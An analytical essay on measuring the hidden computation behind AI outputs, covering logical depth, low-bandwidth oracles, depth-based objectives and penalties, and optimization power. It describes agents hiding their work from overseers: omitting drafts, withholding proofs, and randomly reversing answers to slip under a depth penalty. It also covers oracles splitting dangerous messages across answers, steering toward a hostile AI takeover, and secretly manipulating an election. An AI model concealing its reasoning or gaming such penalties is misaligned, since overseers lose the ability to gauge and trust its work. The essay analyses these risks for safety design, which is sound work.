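An agent that runs a simulation for a year and then decides to do nothing has no output to measure. More often, an agent compares many plans and delivers one. If a short procedure can list the plans, the comparisons leave as little evidence in the output as those of the server that compared a million routes. A program can skip them and specify the chosen plan by its number in the list, which takes only 30 bits even for a billion plans.

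The quality of the winner may still be some evidence of the search, as in Kinniment's slot machine, where each ticket bears a random number between 0 and 1. If a player cashes in a ticket worth 0.999999, the player probably bought many tickets, because only one in a million is that good. But someone who buys a thousand tickets has about one chance in a thousand of getting one as good, so at a significance level of ten bits, the ticket is evidence of only about a thousand purchases. Even this inference requires knowing how rare such tickets are, and an overseer usually won't know how rare equally good plans are. And if the player bought the winning ticket first and then a million more that failed to beat it, the later purchases would not change which ticket the player cashed in.

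Language models that sample several drafts discard work in the same way. Sunehag compares two states of a model. In the first, each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 1/10, so the model needs up to 22 attempts to succeed with 90% reliability. In the second, the probability is 2/5 and the model needs at most five. Both states may return the same answer, and a reader couldn't tell which one produced it. Sunehag's measure of work includes every draft the system generates and tests, although only the answer it returns can count as a success.

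An overseer could require the agent to hand over its drafts along with the answer. The longer output could hold more evidence of the agent's computation, but an agent that wanted to appear to have thought less could leave some drafts out.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, a formula short enough to fit on a postcard settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomial maps. A polynomial map calculates one list of numbers from another by addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, inputs that are close together have different outputs. The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to work by the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. No two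 inputs, however far apart, could then have the same output.

Levent Alpöge, the mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

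(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes a page or two of algebra, and Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

The mathematician Terence Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map, as he explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could be a polynomial of degree 18, with about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one. All of these must cancel to zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for the three components of the map, so there are far more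 equations than unknowns.

The formula is too short to be excellent evidence of a huge computation. Typed on one line, it has 67 characters drawn from 13 different symbols, which takes 268 bits at four bits per character. Apart from the overhead, it therefore can't be deep at any significance level above 268 bits, far less than the few thousand needed for a claim of depth that doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine. If the machine is fixed and standard algebra doesn't count toward program length, a significance of 200 bits would still be overwhelming. A program that tried every formula of this length would need up to 2²⁶⁸ tests, and 200 bits of help would reduce that to 2⁶⁸, or nearly 300 billion billion.

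But Tao's post also shows that the formula has a short program other than blind search. It describes a geometric construction, found after the counterexample, that starts from the multiplication of polynomials. A cubic such as (u − v)(u − 2v)(u − 3v) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which linear factor stands alone. Multiplication therefore maps three pairs of factors to the same cubic. A condition that keeps the linear and quadratic factors from sharing a root makes this map reversible near each point, because a slight change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor.

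The remaining step is to reduce the number of variables to three, which Tao does by fixing one coefficient of the cubic. Up to symmetry, there are only three kinds of restriction, and for one of them, three freely chosen numbers can describe the permitted pairs of factors. In terms of those numbers, multiplication becomes essentially the map that Alpöge announced. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this restriction works, but a short calculation confirms that it does.

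A program that follows this construction would be fast. If its instructions took 150 bits, it couldn't be compressible by more than 150 bits, so the formula would be shallow at any level above that. The difficulty of brute force is good evidence that the formula didn't come from a short blind search, but it may have come from a few good ideas instead of a vast amount of computing, and the formula would be the same in either case. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote. If the model had first spent weeks looking for a two-dimensional counterexample without success, nobody could detect that work from the three-dimensional one.

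### Short answers and influence

A designer might reply that hidden thinking behind a short answer hardly matters, because a short answer can't do much. Proposals for oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions, rely on a similar idea. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a low-bandwidth oracle that must pick its answer from a list, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". More generally, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that might persuade somebody to release the oracle, and allow only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, so the protection doesn't depend on how long it thinks, and nobody has to measure its effort.

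The number of answers an oracle can choose from limits what its hidden thinking can achieve. If there are m possible answers, a random choice would match the oracle's one time in m, so no outcome can be more than m times as likely with the oracle as with a random choice. If tossing a coin between "yes" and "no" would lead to disaster one time in a billion, no oracle can raise that above two in a billion. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes an AI that recommends one of a thousand stocks. A random recommendation would be the best stock one time in 1,000, and the AI makes that outcome likely. An n-bit answer can thus multiply the chance of an outcome by at most 2ⁿ, which is also roughly the limit on the odds it can provide as evidence of thinking.

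This protection disappears quickly as answers get longer or more numerous. A 40-bit answer could make an outcome a trillion times more likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers when only messages of up to five bits are known to be safe. The designers might ask two oracles for five bits each, but unless they can check the first half before receiving the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break down into parts that can be checked one at a time. They also require that an oracle optimize only its reward for the current answer, since otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

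A single decisive choice is harder to deal with, because even a random answer may be dangerous. If one of two options leads to disaster, a coin toss picks it half the time, and an oracle whose goal is the disaster can make it certain with one bit. A commenter on *Contest* (2019), Armstrong's later announcement of prizes for good questions to ask oracles, described such a case. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge, and one of the actions the oracle can recommend would stop it. The oracle could recommend a different action that lets the hostile AI take over and give the oracle its maximum reward. With eight actions to choose from, that recommendation takes three bits.

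Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize part of this problem. They think the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They prefer questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. But people often consult an adviser because they intend to act on the answer, and then the answer helps determine what happens.

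The effect of a few bits depends on the systems that receive them. The 40-bit password might open a diary or a bank's entire payment system. Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid on course for Earth. If each coordinate takes 20 bits, 40 bits determine whether the asteroid hits. Their proposal makes each AI act as if the other were switched off, so neither expects its own coordinate to have a large effect. They warn that a message exempt from a limit on impact can still be very dangerous.

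Armstrong and Levinstein also give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of it, and Alice wins by that vote. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. That is reasonable if the AI couldn't have predicted the effect. But an AI that had secretly simulated the voter for a month, and served apricots in order to elect Alice, would have chosen the winner with a single bit, and the breakfast would have no more logical depth than if the AI had run no simulation.

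## What would an agent do if depth were part of its objective?

An agent whose objective includes depth has a reason to change the depth of its results as well as how much it thinks. A penalty on thinking would push depth down, but the objective that has actually been proposed pushes it up.

### Rewarding the depth that comes from humanity

*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, concerns a machine that is arbitrarily good at achieving any objective its builders write down. The author wants an objective that would keep such a machine from wiping out humanity, and suggests maximizing

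g(u) = D(u) − D(u | h)

Here u describes the universe at some future time, and h describes humanity when the builders set the objective. The description h would include human DNA, the structure of brains, culture, technology and perhaps all of recorded history. D(u) is the depth of the future universe, and D(u | h) is its depth relative to h. The difference is the computation that knowing h saves. An earlier version of the objective maximized the ratio D(u | h)/D(u), which is highest when knowing about humanity saves no computation, the opposite of what the author wanted.

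The proposal responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple objective, any more than they should expect to compress a large file into ten bits. The author replies that g isn't simple in that sense because it contains h, and h contains human values somewhere, even if nobody can point to them.

The author then compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life continues for another couple of thousand years. In the other, the machine has covered the Earth with crystals that turn sunlight into self-replicating machinery, and nothing human is left. The first future is much quicker to compute from h than from nothing, since a program can continue human history from the present. For the second, h saves no time, so g is close to zero.

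So g does penalize erasing every trace of humanity. It rewards little beyond that, because g(u) can't exceed D(h), which is fixed when the builders set the objective. This limit holds because a program can always compute h first and then u from h, which takes about D(h) + D(u | h) steps. Ignoring small changes in time and significance level, D(u) can't exceed this sum. Many futures reach the limit. Suppose h is 10⁴⁰ steps deep, the reference machine is serial, and none of the calculations has a shortcut.

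| Future | D(u) | D(u \| h) | g(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 10⁴⁰ + 10³⁶ | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Crystals, no trace of humanity | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | about 0 |
| Everyone dead, h stored on a disk | 10⁴⁰ | time to copy the disk | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Everyone dead, h scrambled for 10⁴² steps | 10⁴² + 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴² | 10⁴⁰ |

The author claims only that g would keep humanity alive, not that it would produce a good world. The third row contradicts even this weaker claim, because an archive of humanity scores as well as a living humanity.

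The fourth row resembles an objection from the comments. Key stretching protects a password by hashing it many times, so that each guess takes longer to check. One commenter predicted that the machine would hash h this way and tile the universe with the result. The author answered that tiling would cap the depth of the universe. Further hashing would raise that depth again, but it would raise both terms of g equally, so the machine would neither gain nor lose by it.

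Other critics doubted that g had much to do with what people value. One compared a factory where enslaved people serve as the parts of a giant computer with a school where everybody makes art about the human condition. The author thought the school would score higher because its art draws on humanity, whereas the factory's calculations could run on anything. The critic saw no reason to expect a difference. The ceiling supports the critic, since both futures preserve humanity and can score about D(h). The same critic argued that human values are a small target in a very large space, so we should expect an objective to miss them unless there is good evidence that it hits.

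In the discussion of *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, one reader imagined a machine that puts people in stasis pods and superheats the moon to make the universe more complex. The author correctly replied that this would raise entropy, not depth, because random details are shallow, but conceded that freezing humanity and filling space with an intricate fractal might score higher on the objective. Another reader asked why the builders shouldn't just order the machine to preserve h. The author answered that nobody knows which parts of humanity are essential, so h should include everything that might be. The reader pointed out that a direct order could use the same description of h.

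The author also offers a variant that replaces the least running time with an average over all programs that print the string, giving shorter programs more weight. An ordinary weighted average is infinite for every string, because a program can idle for any length of time before it prints its output. For example, an instruction to idle for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps might take 100 bits. Those bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but the program still adds about 2⁹⁰⁰ steps to the average, and longer idling adds more without limit.

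### Depth as a standard of value

In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) considers depth as a standard of good that isn't centered on humans. A good deed would be one that adds something hard to replace to the universe. Literature, genomes, ecosystems and complicated thoughts would all have value, and destroying the last copy of a good book would be much worse than destroying one of many copies.

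Bennett himself raises two difficulties. The first is that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good, and a possible answer he gives is to average over the consequences. The bombing of Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts, relationships and artifacts within seconds, some of which could not be recovered, even in principle, from the rubble and the survivors' memories. The other difficulty is that a second copy of a book adds hardly any depth, yet most people want a second happy person to count for as much as the first. Bennett suggests that people's experiences differ so much that they are not copies of each other. When a listener asked whether the same was true of every tree that a beaver fells, Bennett replied that individuality fades somewhere between humans and bacteria.

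His answer about people works only if depth is measured on a serial reference machine. A sufficiently parallel machine could compute a million different lives at once, so together they would be hardly deeper than the longest of them.

Delahaye and Vidal, in *Universal ethics*, turn the idea into three imperatives: to preserve, augment and recursively promote organized complexity. The essay *Measuring Complexity* objects that depth measures the computation needed to produce a thing, and that valuing a thing for the work put into it repeats the mistake of Marx's labor theory of value. When two tools do the same job, the simpler one is usually better. The ephemeris for an imaginary solar system supports the objection, because it is deep but useless. Bennett expects that a mathematical ethics is possible in theory but won't appeal to many people.

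### Penalizing depth

A thinking penalty based on depth comes close to an objective of minimizing depth if it applies to the whole world. An agent under this penalty could improve its score by destroying deep things that existed before it did. The LessWrong post remarks in passing that a machine built to minimize depth would be "trying to stop time", an idea that seemed too bizarre to pursue.

The slow growth law gives no protection against an agent that destroys depth, because it only limits how fast a process can create depth. An agent could overwrite a library in the time it takes to write that many zeros or coin tosses. But destroying one library would gain the agent very little. Most of what surrounds us is evidence of the same long history, and Bennett thinks that even a major asteroid impact would probably spare some copies of Shakespeare and of the human genome. The agent would have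 to remove nearly all traces of life and civilization before the world's depth fell much. It therefore has almost no incentive to destroy anything unless it is capable enough to destroy nearly everything, in which case the incentive to do so is enormous.

The agent would only have to deal with durable records, because most details that nobody writes down leave the Earth at the speed of light, and nobody can catch up with them. Bennett estimates that the Earth radiates about 10³⁰ bits of entropy per square meter into space each year, while its rocks can durably record only about 10²².

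Relative depth removes this incentive. An intact library adds no depth relative to a record w of the earlier world, so burning it doesn't raise the agent's score. But burning it doesn't lower the score either, because a burnt library is also quick to compute from w. To discourage this, the designer could add a penalty on D(w | u), the depth of the old world w relative to the new world u. The penalty would be high if restoring what the agent destroyed required a long calculation, which is close to Bennett's idea of something hard to replace. It would still not count the loss of completely random details, however much somebody cared about them.

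The starting-state baseline counts other people's later work against the agent, so the agent benefits when they stop thinking. The inaction baseline removes most of this incentive.

No baseline gives the agent a reason to show its work, and a depth penalty discourages it from doing so. Suppose the penalty is one point for every 10¹² steps of depth, and somebody asks whether a conjecture is true. The agent finds a proof that is 10¹⁵ steps deep relative to the world at the start. It loses 1,000 points if it delivers the proof, but almost nothing if it answers only "true", because a single word is too short to be evidence of anything. The agent has done the same thinking in both cases, so the penalty only makes it withhold the proof, which people could have checked.

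An agent can also reduce the penalty with random filler, but the filler has to replace something the agent computed, because padding hardly changes depth. If the overseer measures depth at a significance level of 30 bits, correct answers to the hundred yes-or-no questions that each require a billion steps are about 70 billion steps deep. If the agent reverses 25 of those answers at random, only about 22 bits of evidence remain, which is below the 30-bit level, so the batch is shallow. An agent under a heavy enough penalty would therefore answer every question correctly and then reverse a quarter of its answers. In a batch of a thousand it would have to reverse about 400, which would leave the answers of little use, so this method works best on short outputs.

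Some randomness of this kind would be welcome. If nobody minds which of several equally good berths a ship uses, choosing one at random takes less computation than optimizing the choice, and it is also what a mild optimizer should do.

### Shallow but extreme

An agent could satisfy a depth penalty without being mild, even if it never hid its work. If it turned everything within its reach into identical paperclips, the resulting world would be almost as shallow as a run of zeros, because a short loop describes it, and it would be shallow relative to any baseline. By contrast, a computer-checked proof may be very deep but have no effect beyond being stored in a file.

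Designing the first nuclear weapon, Bennett's example, took long calculations, and a detailed design might well be deep relative to a world without such weapons. If so, the penalty would count against an agent that produced one. It would do little to deter an agent from launching existing missiles, because that takes only one short, shallow command.

The difficulty of finding a solution is also a poor guide to its danger. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and concludes that such an AI is nothing to fear. Mildness depends on how much the agent changes the world, which requires a different measure.

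### Counting improbability instead of steps

Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008. Like depth, it looks only at the result, but it counts how improbable the outcome was and not how long it took to compute. As Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimization power of x = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good as x)

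Achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization, since a quarter of them are at least that good. A one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that something was optimizing, much as Bennett treats a deep object as evidence of a long computation.

The two measures give different results for the 40-bit password. An agent that wants exactly that password and gets it scores 40 bits regardless of method, because only one string in 2⁴⁰ will do. The table compares an agent that guesses correctly at the first attempt, one that searches through every candidate, and one with a device that reports whether each guess is too high or too low.

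| How the agent finds the password | Trials | Optimization power | Depth at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess, given the hash | 1 | 40 bits | about a million trials |
| Full search, given the hash | up to 1.1 trillion | 40 bits | about a million trials |
| Higher-or-lower answers | about 40 | 40 bits | about 20 trials |

Neither measure distinguishes the lucky guess from the full search, because both agents produce the same string. Depth does distinguish a hard problem from an easy one, since a slower hash makes the password deeper while the optimization power stays at 40 bits. An agent that wants a million zeros and writes them scores a million bits on Yudkowsky's measure, although the string is shallow.

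Yudkowsky meant to leave effort out of his measure. A commenter described two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with many, and felt that finding the highest point in the second should count for more. Yudkowsky classed this as measuring "how much effort something takes", which depends on the searcher. One mind may get stuck on a problem that another solves with a short program. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers wrote once but which has to search again in every game.

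Optimization power becomes an estimate of effort if the agent is known to search blindly. An outcome that only one random draw in a million can match is then about 368,000 times more likely if the agent took the best of a million draws than if it drew once. An agent that knows where to look could reach the same outcome with little searching, so the outcome is not similar evidence of its effort.

Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* divides the score by the resources used and calls the result intelligence. A commenter had noticed that without a correction like this, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Dovetail, a group that studies optimization, now uses "optimization power" only for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. At a million trials per second, the lucky guesser achieves 40 million bits per second. The full search can take nearly 13 days,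 or about 0.00004 bits per second. Both measures distinguish luck from search, but only for someone who already has a record of the time or resources the agent used.

Yudkowsky's measure has one clear advantage over depth for keeping an agent mild. He also describes a version for plans, which measures how small a fraction of possible plans have an expected score at least as high as the chosen plan's. Suppose one plan in a million would paint a car pink with probability at least 0.999, and one in a billion would do so with probability at least 0.9999. These thresholds correspond to about 20 and 30 bits, so a penalty on these bits would discourage the additional paint and sensors. A penalty on depth might not, since buying more paint takes very little calculation. The version for outcomes wouldn't help either if the agent cares only whether at least one car is pink, because a street full of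 pink cars then ranks no higher than one pink car.

Unlike depth, the measure requires knowing the agent's preferences. It also requires a way to weigh the possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews versions that use the probability of each outcome if the agent takes some default action. It also looks for a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, but finds none that works. Adding a terrible outcome that can never happen changes the value of one candidate. Another candidate doubles whenever the utilities double, even though the unit of utility is arbitrary.

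A commenter on that review imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more bits. This would be a serious defect in a measure of effort, but it is an advantage in a limit on extreme outcomes, because the choice of button is a single bit and its depth doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. The same commenter thought the hardest part was deciding what would happen by default. The number of bits it takes to get a taco depends on how likely one was to turn up anyway, and that is more likely in Berkeley than in a desert.
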